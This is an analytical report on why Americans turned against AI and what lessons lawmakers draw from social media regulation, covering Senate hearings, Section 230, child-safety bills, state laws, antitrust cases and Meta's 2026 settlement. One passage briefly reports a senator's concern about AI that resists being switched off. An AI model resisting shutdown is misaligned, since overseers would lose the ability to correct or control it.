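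The timing mostly fits the critics' case. Amodei's warning about jobs fell between the two Quinnipiac polls, and concern jumped in 2023 in the same months as a widely reported statement, signed by Altman and Amodei, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But in Pew's June survey, a couple of weeks after Amodei's warning about jobs, only 9% of those who saw high risks gave job losses as their main reason. If the warning had a large effect, it took time to spread, and by then people were also hearing about layoffs and the experiences of friends looking for work.

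Gallup and Pew had finished their surveys by June 2026, so later warnings about AI can't explain the turn against AI in those surveys. One such warning, from an Anthropic employee who said AI could end humanity, had 142 million views on X in September, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Krugman thinks AI companies made frightening predictions for money, partly to impress investors and partly to scare other businesses into adopting AI before their competitors did. That might explain the predictions about jobs, but it's a poor explanation of the warnings about runaway AI, which Altman and Amodei were already making in the 2010s, when they had little to sell. Ma points out that both later softened what they said about jobs as their companies prepared to go public.

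City Journal, which the conservative Manhattan Institute publishes, also blames alarmism, but adds that established businesses exploit people's fears. For example, when New York's governor dropped a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City, a drivers' group backed by Uber welcomed it. The magazine also cites a survey of 6,000 business leaders who expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years. If those leaders are right, the public's fears about jobs are greatly exaggerated, but such fears still affect opinion.

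### Forced use, generated content and schools

Krugman argues that many people resent AI because they can't avoid it. Employers push staff to use it, he writes, partly because financial markets reward companies that adopt AI quickly, and Google has put AI into its search engine without letting people opt out. This could turn people who never minded Facebook against AI. It may be particularly damaging for Google, which kept much of the public's goodwill through the techlash because people liked its search engine.

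The resentment is easy to find online but hard to measure. Surveys show how many people use AI at work, but not how many would stop if their managers let them. The timing also gives Krugman's explanation little support. Google began showing AI summaries to all its American users in May 2024, yet a year later Gallup found considerably less hostility to AI than in 2023. Young adults were an exception, and some of the rise in their hostility before May 2025 could be a reaction to having AI added to so many of the products they use.

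Low-quality AI-generated text and pictures, often called "slop", may also cause hostility to AI. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that most Americans think it's very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI made something, and that over half have little or no confidence that they can. Much slop reaches people through social media, so someone annoyed by a feed full of fake pictures may think worse of both AI and Facebook. The two attitudes would then look linked even if neither had caused the other.

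Artists object mainly that companies trained AI on their work without asking and now sell something that competes with them. Some oppose AI for several reasons. To Vima quotes Ndubisi Okoye, a muralist and advertising creative director in Detroit, who filed a public comment against a data center because of its effect on the environment and also fears losing work to AI.

AI's effect on education worries far more people. Bloomberg Government reports that a growing majority of Americans fear AI will hurt education, and students see the effects for themselves. In Pew's research, adults under 30 are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say chatbots help it. This may partly explain why young people's opinion of AI began to worsen before their fear for jobs jumped.

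People also distinguish between uses of AI. In a 2024 Pew survey described by The Next Web, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, but only 24% expected one on education and 23% on jobs. The 20-point gap between medicine and education must come mostly from what people think AI does in each, because the same industry supplies the AI and blanket suspicion of the companies should have lowered all three figures. Such suspicion may well have kept the figure for medicine below half.

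### How distrust changes a warning

These causes may strengthen one another, as Krugman argues. If people trust a company that predicts large job losses, they may take the prediction as a useful warning and assume that the company will help, but if they distrust the company, the prediction sounds like a threat. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters doubt that the people running AI companies will act for the good of society. Many of these voters still seem to believe what the leaders say about jobs. They can think that Amodei knows what AI will do and also doubt that he will protect anyone from it.

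Distrust may also make the industry's reassurances useless. Brandom wrote of AI's effects that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn’t worried makes me more worried". Amodei observed that most people now find it deceptive when companies say AI will cure cancer. If people believe bad news from the industry and dismiss good news, their opinion of AI will tend to fall with each new development.

This makes it harder to say how much of the hostility has carried over from social media. In the invented example earlier, 60% of people who distrust technology companies disliked AI, compared with 35% of everyone else. Suppose that before anyone warned about jobs, the figures were 35% and 30%. The warnings would then have raised dislike of AI by 25 percentage points among people who distrust the companies and by 5 points among everyone else. Suppose also, as before, that the techlash raises the share of the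 public who distrust the companies from 30% to 60%.

| Invented figures, share of all people who dislike AI | Distrust at 60% | Distrust at 30% | Difference made by the techlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 33% | 31.5% | 1.5 points |
| After the warnings | 50% | 42.5% | 7.5 points |

The techlash adds 7.5 points after the warnings but would have added only 1.5 without them. The other 6 points require both causes, so Brandom could truthfully attribute them to Facebook and Baker to Amodei. For the same reason, estimates of how much each cause contributes can add up to more than 100%.

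To test whether distrust works this way, researchers could show a warning about jobs to a random half of a sample, then check whether it had more effect on people who had earlier said they distrusted technology companies.

Gallup's figures for young adults give only limited support to the idea that distrust of business explains hostility to AI. In 2025, 30% of young adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 31% of all adults, so greater distrust doesn't explain why young adults turned against AI more sharply over the following year. By 2026 their trust had fallen to 20%, and the share with no trust at all had risen from 29% to 41%. Their distrust seems to have grown alongside their fear for jobs rather than before it.

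## What lessons from social media are applied to AI?

American politicians of both parties say that Congress handled social media badly and must not repeat the mistake with AI. They want Congress to act early, keep AI companies liable for harm, protect children first and not let the industry regulate itself. Others, notably the Republican senator Ted Cruz, think light rules made the American internet a success and want the same for AI. The comparison with social media is a fairly good guide to how AI companies behave, especially now that ChatGPT carries advertising. It's less useful on liability, because a chatbot writes its own answers, and of little use on dangers that social media never posed, such as mass unemployment.

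### How the comparison entered politics

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading a statement ChatGPT had written. He then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to do better on AI, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

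Several others made the same comparison that day. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said the country must not be as late in regulating AI as it had been with social media. Marcus said slow action on social media had locked in many bad decisions. When Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he wasn't sure he was happy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman replied, "Me, either." Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, began with older precedents, asking whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

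Campaigners took up the argument within days. Carlton and Neikrie (2023), who both worked for groups seeking to reform social media, wrote that the senators' consensus was based on not making the same mistakes again. One would expect this if the techlash reached AI through organised politics, although the senators made the argument publicly before the campaigners did.

At the next hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal said the mistake with social media had been "to delay and disregard the dangers", according to the second record in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) series. Hawley now made the comparison too, saying "It's all the same people" and naming Google, Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic, the company in front of him, was not one of them, but he pointed out that the big firms had invested in many of the new ones.

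By the third hearing, on September 12, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had a plan to license companies developing high-risk AI, create an independent oversight body, and establish legal liability for harm. Blumenthal warned that AI would be even harder to contain than social media if Congress acted too late, and he hoped for legislation by the end of the year (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). Hawley said that Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world" (PYMNTS, *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*).

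No such law followed, although politicians kept repeating the lesson about delay. Three years later, Coons told CNN that the country "cannot afford to miss this moment" (Raw Story, *Cannot afford to miss this moment*, 2026), and Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

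### Acting early

The case for acting early is that a technology gets harder to change once people depend on it and companies have built a business around it. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) gives privacy as an example. Even where governments passed strong privacy laws, they did so long after social media companies had come to rely on personal data, and the business of tracking people for advertisers survived.

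But Congress did act early on the internet, including by passing the Section 230 liability shield eight years before Facebook existed. Senator Amy Klobuchar acknowledged this at the July hearing, saying that Congress had done some things, perhaps for good reasons at the time, and then nothing more. So the history of social media shows the risks of leaving early rules unrevised as well as the risks of delay.

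The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is obvious, control has become difficult and expensive. One way to address this is to create an agency that can change its rules as it learns. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed one in May 2023 that would be "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Durbin made a similar point, saying that the Senate was designed to slow things down. The agency would have been a departure from how Congress treated social media, but it is one of the parts of the 2023 plan that Congress never adopted.

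### No Section 230 for AI

Graham also made the most concrete argument for keeping AI companies liable. He described a mother who tells a company three times that bullies are using its app against her child, in breach of the company's terms of use. She gets no reply, the child dies by suicide, and the mother can't sue. When he asked the witnesses whether they agreed that this shouldn't happen again, Altman said yes and added that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework" for AI.

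By July, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Hawley later brought it to the Senate floor, where it failed to pass. His speech, quoted in his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, was partly about censorship, because he believes tech companies used their legal protection to silence people they disliked. Blumenthal talked mainly about harm. Their parties have different complaints about social media and never agreed on how to reform Section 230, but both men could support this short AI bill because it only withholds Section 230 protection from an industry that may not have it anyway.

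Most of the evidence suggests that Section 230 doesn't protect AI companies from liability for what their models generate. It covers only other people's words, and Marcus told the senators that generating content is fundamentally different from reproducing it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it is no defence for what ChatGPT creates, according to Reason. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet ruled on the question. By the following summer, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the provision to generative AI in the early stages of a case. OpenAI didn't invoke it when a radio host sued over a story that ChatGPT had made up about him. The company won on ordinary defamation law, as Institute for Security and Technology's *Design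 Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains.

Immunity for chatbots would also do more damage than immunity for platforms does. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue its author, but if ChatGPT defames someone unprompted, there is nobody to sue besides the company. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, quoted by Reason, therefore thinks immunity would leave the victim with no recourse.

The lesson is therefore sound, but following it might not change much. A bill that rules out Section 230 as a defense would save victims some time and uncertainty in court. It wouldn't settle who is responsible when one company trains a model, another builds an app on it and a user asks the question. Altman raised this in 2023 as the difficult part. The bill also wouldn't settle whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of a bereaved mother's claims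 against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead but declined to rule on the First Amendment question, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

### Children first

Protecting children is the lesson that has carried over most easily from social media to AI. At the September 2023 hearing, Hawley told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that he didn't want 13-year-olds to be the company's "guinea pig", as he said had happened with social media (KUOW, *I don't want 13 year olds to be your guinea pig*). In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18. These are AI systems designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Senator Katie Britt's office presents the bill as building on her earlier work on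 social media, including a bill to keep young children off it (*U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*).

In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee went further, advancing a package that covers both technologies in another unanimous vote. It would regulate social media and require AI companies to offer "family accounts", through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

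Protecting children from AI has clear political appeal, because concern about children was the one part of the techlash that Republicans and Democrats shared almost equally. Copying the measures used for social media is riskier. A company can't treat children differently unless it knows who is a child, and it may have to check everyone's age to find out. Roll Call reports that NetChoice, an industry group, told senators the GUARD Act would force AI companies to build stores of sensitive personal data that criminals would try to steal. NetChoice represents companies that would have to obey the law, but the worry is reasonable, particularly for people who remember Cambridge Analytica.

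### Not relying on self-regulation

Senator Richard Blumenthal said "I'm done with 'trust us'" at the vote on the GUARD Act (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*). He said experience had shown that social media companies couldn't be relied on to regulate themselves, and he expected no better from AI companies.

Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, thinks openness in AI is now voluntary, much as it was in social media. In the late 2010s social media companies began letting outside researchers use their data. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter started charging researchers up to tens of thousands of dollars a month, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring what spread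 on Facebook and Instagram. Even California's main AI safety law and the EU's AI Act rely mostly on AI companies choosing their own tests and publishing the results.

OpenAI's record also suggests that Congress shouldn't assume a company's goodwill will last. In May 2023 Altman told Graham that the government should license powerful AI, and Durbin said he couldn't remember big companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. Just over two years later, OpenAI was among the companies that had embraced Cruz's hands-off approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found technology companies trying to word state bills to exempt some of their key products.

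*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) is gentler on the industry. Appel, a Stanford researcher who had worked on two projects with Meta, writes that self-regulation "did not always work" but thinks AI companies could still copy parts of it, such as large safety teams and independent oversight boards. Belli would rather copy food law, which defines what is safe and has officials take samples to check. The withdrawals of access between 2021 and 2024 support Belli's view that voluntary measures don't last. However, it is much harder for officials to measure whether a chatbot is a bad influence than to measure bacteria in milk.

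### The case for light rules

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. At a hearing in May 2025, where Altman was a witness, he said the United States had to choose between its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control". According to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he praised Washington for regulating the internet in the 1990s with an "intentionally and decisively light touch". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) agreed with him the same day.

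In *Will AI's Future be American?*, Cruz calls this "a playbook that works" and credits it with decades of American dominance in technology. He proposed a law that would let AI companies ask for a two-year waiver from federal rules that hinder them, as long as they managed the risks and reported any incidents. He thinks existing laws on crime, contracts, consumer protection and child safety already cover AI. He also argues that a patchwork of heavy regulation would favour the largest companies because only they can afford the lawyers. That argument should appeal to people who dislike those companies.

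Light rules for the internet made possible much that is easy to miss if you look only at Facebook's scandals. Most of the world's largest internet companies are American, and YouTube and Wikipedia probably wouldn't have grown as they did if anyone could have sued them over every upload or edit. Americans still like the internet far more than they like social media.

Cruz's evidence is weaker than his general point, though. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributes the gap to technology and shale gas and oil, but much of it reflects a strong dollar, faster American population growth and Britain's departure from the EU. Adjusted for prices, the two economies are still close in size. He also says that Europe required prior approval for internet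 businesses, but an EU law of 2000 forbade member states to require it and gave websites some protection from liability for what users posted. Europe's best-known privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect only in 2018, when Google and Facebook already dominated the market. Heavy regulation can't have been the main reason that Europe failed to produce its own Google in the 1990s. A shortage of venture capital and a market split between many languages are more likely reasons.

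Lawfare questions whether deregulation is what makes a country competitive, since the CHIPS Act, which few would call deregulation, also helped the United States in AI. It adds that some limits on AI companies might increase public trust and so encourage people to use AI. That argument is more relevant to AI than it was to the internet, because people liked the internet from the start, while few are now enthusiastic about AI.

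Cruz and Blumenthal can both be right about the past. Cruz praises the 1996 Telecommunications Act for deregulating, while Blumenthal calls Section 230, which was part of that act, a mistake. Light rules probably helped to create both the industry and some of its harms, so the disagreement is over whether Congress could have prevented the harms without losing much of the industry. Cruz already thinks it could in the case of children. He wants to ban under-13s from social media and, with the Democrat Brian Schatz, has introduced a bill that would let parents limit a child's time on chatbots.

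### How alike are they?

Appel compared generative AI and social media on 21 features and found that they share 12, such as recording what users do, learning their preferences and hiding how the system makes decisions. The count doesn't mean much by itself, because some of the shared features are trivial. For example, both let people in different places communicate, as a telephone does. The differences that Appel and Belli describe matter more for law.

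| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | Mostly users | Mostly the company's AI |
| When the company moderates it | Mostly after someone posts it | Before the user sees it |
| Who can see it | Often the public | The user and the company |
| When it arrives | Continuously, without being asked for | Usually when the user asks |
| What the product is for | Mainly communication | Almost anything |

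Appel considers most of the differences between social media and AI to be matters of degree. That seems right about many of them, but not about authorship, which determines whether Section 230 applies.

Social media and AI chatbots both spread quickly. Pew found that 5% of American adults used social media in 2005 and half did by 2011. Chatbots reached about half of adults in little more than three years. Both are also opaque to outsiders, and chatbots may be more so. Belli notes that researchers can study a social media feed from outside by collecting what it shows people, whereas only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Copying the bills that would open social media data to researchers might therefore do little to open up chatbots, unless users also agreed to donate their conversations.

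In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), an essay for MIT Technology Review, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier blame the harm done by social media on advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They predict that AI will have all five.

Sanders and Schneier's prediction about advertising has held up best. When Hawley asked in 2023 about AI that competes for people's attention, Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have an advertising business and would love people to use ChatGPT less, because it was short of computer chips. He also told Klobuchar, "this is not social media". Belli reports that ChatGPT now shows advertisements to some users. Advertising strengthens the incentive to increase use, because extra use by someone on a flat subscription uses computing power and earns the company nothing, whereas extra use by someone who sees advertisements can pay for itself.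 Subscription companies still need customers to come back, so the incentive was never entirely absent. Sanders and Schneier also worried that users wouldn't know whether a chatbot had recommended a product because it was good or because the manufacturer had paid.

Surveillance could be worse with chatbots than on social media, because many people tell a chatbot about their health or their marriage, while Facebook had to guess what people wanted from what they clicked on.

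Virality and lock-in are weaker parallels. Altman called ChatGPT a "single-player experience", and a false answer reaches one person unless somebody posts it elsewhere. Lock-in on Facebook comes largely from friends who won't all leave together. Someone who leaves a chatbot loses only the information it has built up about them, though that could be a lot for someone who treats it as a friend. Social networks tend towards monopoly because people join the one their friends use. AI may do so too, but because the most advanced models cost so much to build. Rules that let users move their data, which Sanders and Schneier recommend, would do more about lock-in than about monopoly.

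Nearly two years later, Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, relied less on similarities between the two technologies and more on poor decisions by governments and the public. They still wanted privacy law, but also suggested that states tax AI companies to pay for job training and mental health care. Job losses were hardly an issue for social media, so by then the comparison was more a reason to act than a guide to which policies to adopt.

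### What a lawmaker could overlook

Comparing AI to social media draws attention to the dangers they share, but many of AI's other dangers have no counterpart in social media. At the July 2023 hearing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could enable many more people to misuse biology. Social media regulation offers no model for preventing such misuse, controlling an AI system that acts on its own, or helping people whose work AI takes over.

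Senator Blumenthal called job losses perhaps his "biggest nightmare" and talked about AI that resists being switched off. For the most serious dangers, senators and their witnesses looked to nuclear power rather than social media as a model. Senator Graham compared an AI licence to permission to build a nuclear plant, and Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global standards. But the bills that have since won unanimous committee votes are about children and chatbots, where AI most resembles social media. That may be because those bills are easier to agree on and because bereaved parents have come to Congress to ask for them. Still, if Congress mainly wants to avoid repeating its mistake with social media, it could easily neglect problems it has never faced.

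A lawmaker might also forget that a chatbot has more uses than a news feed. The same product can be a homework helper, a programming tool and a companion, and a rule about chatbots may affect all three uses. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) therefore calls for clear definitions with exemptions. The difficulty, as McQue's reporting shows, is that the companies have been asking for exemptions.

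### Were the harms of social media overstated?

Ambrose is also one of the clearest critics of the whole comparison. In a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, Ambrose argues that lawmakers responded to the "real or alleged harms" of social media with flawed measures, such as age checks and bans, and are now recycling those measures for chatbots. By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. Ambrose thinks many of them rely on vague definitions of harm and on the idea that people become addicted to being online.

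Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for rules on chatbots. Ambrose would like companies to address conversations about suicide and disclose paid content, and wants parents to be able to mark a child's device once, so that apps can identify child users without checking everyone's age.

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, goes further and calls the campaign to ban TikTok a moral panic. Politicians had called the app a national security threat because its owner, ByteDance, was Chinese. Masnick points out that their concerns vanished after investors friendly to Trump took control, even though ByteDance kept 19.9% and people kept using the same app. That is a good reason to doubt the politicians' sincerity, but weaker evidence about whether the app was dangerous, since they may have stopped worrying about a real risk.

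The critics have a point about the evidence. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and they have found little sign that Russian accounts changed votes in 2016. Appel, who favours learning from social media, concedes that nobody has comprehensively evaluated its effects, and cites a study that found no evidence for conservatives' complaint that moderation is biased against them. Senators who call Congress's delay a disaster are assuming answers to unsettled questions.

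If social media does teenagers little harm on average, the case for copying age limits and bans is much weaker, but the case for outside audits hardly changes, because Facebook suspended researchers' accounts and Meta closed CrowdTangle. Lawmakers may also not need to rely on evidence of harm from social media. Families suing over chatbots can often produce the conversations, which show what the product wrote to a particular child. A transcript can't prove that a chatbot caused a death, but it is more direct evidence than researchers have usually had about a news feed.

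## What did anger at social media change in American law?

Anger at social media has changed American law slowly, and more through the states and the courts than through Congress. Congress has questioned technology executives many times since 2016 but has passed only a few narrow laws about platforms. The biggest result so far came from a lawsuit. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay the states up to about $18 billion over ten years and to limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. That was nearly a decade after the 2016 election, a rough guide to how long hostility to AI might take to change the law.

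### How opinion becomes policy

In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem goes through a cycle. A dramatic event alarms people about one that has existed for years, and they demand a quick solution. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and how many people benefit from things as they are. Then they become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue takes over. Agencies and programmes created during the alarm often survive and keep working after most people have stopped paying attention. If Downs is right, most action against platforms should have started in the years of scandal, and some of it should have continued regardless of the public's mood.

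The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat, most fully in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). They write the demand for more policy as R = P* − P, where P* is how much policy people want and P is how much they have. Politicians respond to a large R by raising P, which shrinks R, so demand for more policy falls even though the amount people want hasn't changed. Suppose people want regulation at 70 on a scale of 100 and have 40. Demand is 30, and a law that raises regulation to 60 cuts demand to 10. If the model applies to platform regulation, demand should persist while the government does little and fall once it acts, provided people notice.

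Pepper Culpepper, also a political scientist, explains in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) why companies often get their way even when they are unpopular. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain from it and largely deferred to the companies, which understood the details. When voters do pay attention to an issue, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise and lobbying count for less. Americans think badly of technology companies but almost never name technology as the country's most important problem, so Culpepper's theory implies that the companies should usually win, and lose mainly when a scandal draws public attention.

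### Congress

The Kids Online Safety Act has come closest to becoming a major federal law on platforms. It would have given them a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to stop their design features from contributing to harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, together with an update to children's privacy law. A House committee then approved an amended version, but House leaders never brought it to the floor, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

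The sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, reintroduced it in May 2025. That December, House Republicans drafted their own version, which dropped the duty of care and added a clause overriding state laws. In August 2026, two years after the Senate passed the bill, senators were still moving online child-safety rules through committee.

Culpepper's theory fits this fairly well. Senators voted publicly on a subject that bereaved parents had made hard to ignore, whereas House leaders could stop the bill without a recorded vote. Meta and Google had lobbied against the bill. But other technology companies, including Microsoft and Snap, supported it, and some of its strongest opponents were civil liberties groups. They feared that officials would use the duty of care to make platforms remove lawful posts, for example about gender identity. The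 House speaker, Mike Johnson, also had worries about free speech.

Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law, which would have been the most direct response to Cambridge Analytica. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, which shows that its members broadly agreed there was a problem. But Californian politicians objected to the bill's preemption of state law, meaning that it would have overridden state laws on the same subject, including parts of California's own privacy law. The full House never voted on it. A second attempt collapsed in June 2024 when the committee cancelled its meeting on the bill.

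The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, shows that Congress can pass a narrow law to protect victims who are easy to sympathise with. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all supported it, so its passage is weak evidence that Congress can act against the companies' wishes. Congress did act against one company's wishes in 2024, when it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, but it did so more out of fear of China than anger at social media.

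This inaction is some evidence for the thermostat model. Federal regulation barely changed between 2018 and 2024, and Pew found the same level of public support for more regulation in both years. But the model doesn't explain why support rose and fell in between, since Congress had done almost nothing for people to react to. It also assumes that politicians respond to public demand, which they mostly didn't do on this subject.

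### State laws and the judges who block them

States passed privacy and age-check laws that Congress didn't. About 20 states now have general privacy laws, starting with California in 2018. From 2023, many required platforms to check users' ages or get a parent's permission before a minor could open an account. NetChoice, the industry group, sued over most of these age and consent laws and won many of the early cases. Federal judges struck down Arkansas's law in March 2025 and Ohio's the following month. Judges tended to find that such laws restricted too much lawful speech, because minors have a First Amendment right to read and speak, and a platform can't identify minors without also checking adults.

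Later in 2025 the courts became more receptive to the states. In June the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. In August it let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media while NetChoice's case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14 while the case against that ban continued.

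Other states tried to regulate how platforms are designed. In 2022 California required companies to assess how their products might harm children before releasing them, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2023 and again in 2025. A second Californian law, from 2024, restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 an appeals court let most of that law stand but blocked the requirement that platforms hide like counts from minors by default. Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, and NetChoice sued before the limit took effect.

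None of the three theories explains much about how judges rule. A company that loses in a legislature because an issue is salient can still win in court, where salience should matter much less. NetChoice has repeatedly won in court after losing in legislatures.

### Antitrust

The main antitrust cases also started during the scandals. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he rejected the government's request to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two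 markets in advertising technology.

The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook (now Meta) in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors. Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company in November 2025. He found that Meta had no monopoly by then because it was competing with TikTok and YouTube for users' time.

These results are almost the reverse of what the public wanted. Facebook was the only company that more people wanted to break up than to leave alone, yet Meta won, while the better-liked Google lost twice. The delay also mattered, because when enforcement is slow, a court can end up judging a market that no longer resembles the one people were angry about. TikTok didn't exist when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, and Mehta wrote that the arrival of generative AI had changed the course of the search case.

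### The child-safety trials

Section 230 had defeated many earlier lawsuits over what people saw on platforms. The newer child-safety cases challenge what the companies themselves did. Plaintiffs object to design features, such as endless feeds and nighttime notifications, and accuse the companies of lying about safety. Judges have disagreed about how many of these features Section 230 protects, but it doesn't protect a company's own false statements.

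New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and in March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child. A few weeks before the August settlement, a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps, and that Meta said it would appeal.

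The larger case grew out of The Wall Street Journal's 2021 stories, which prompted attorneys general from eight states to investigate, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A group of states sued in October 2023. They said Meta had used features that encouraged compulsive use, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She found that the two sides still disagreed about important facts, such as how much Meta knew about its under-13 users.

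The trial opened in Oakland on August 18 with four of the states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that they wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties. Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta, testified that the company's own studies had found far more harm to young users than it admitted in public. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the states then questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a feature that reminds teenagers to take a break. They accused him of promoting it in public when few teenagers used it. Meta settled the next day, without admitting wrongdoing and before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify.

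### The sums and the states

News reports put the settlement at $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. PPC Land (2026) added up the payments listed in the agreement:

| Payment by Meta | Guaranteed | Only if rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments | $11,657 million | $5,024 million |
| Older complaints about Facebook data | $459 million | – |
| States' legal costs | $75 million | – |
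| Total | $12,191 million | $5,024 million |

The two totals add up to $17.2 billion, which the states announced as "up to $17.1 billion". JURIST explains that the figure of about $18 billion includes Texas's separate deal, worth more than $1 billion. Meta also uses the larger figure and says about $5.3 billion of it is conditional. That is slightly more than the table shows, probably because some of Texas's money is conditional too.

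The guaranteed instalments cost Meta about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's maximum payment under the multistate deal is less than a tenth of what the four states had wanted, although penalties claimed before a trial are usually much higher than anyone expects to collect. The deal is still the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco deals of the 1990s, according to New Jersey's attorney general, cited in The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

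The number of states also varies between reports because people counted different things. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives 52, which matches that list once Texas is added. New Mexico and Florida are the only states outside both deals. Smaller numbers refer to the federal lawsuit alone, which had 33 states according to The Texas Tribune (2026) and 29 according to Ortutay. Other states sued in their own courts.

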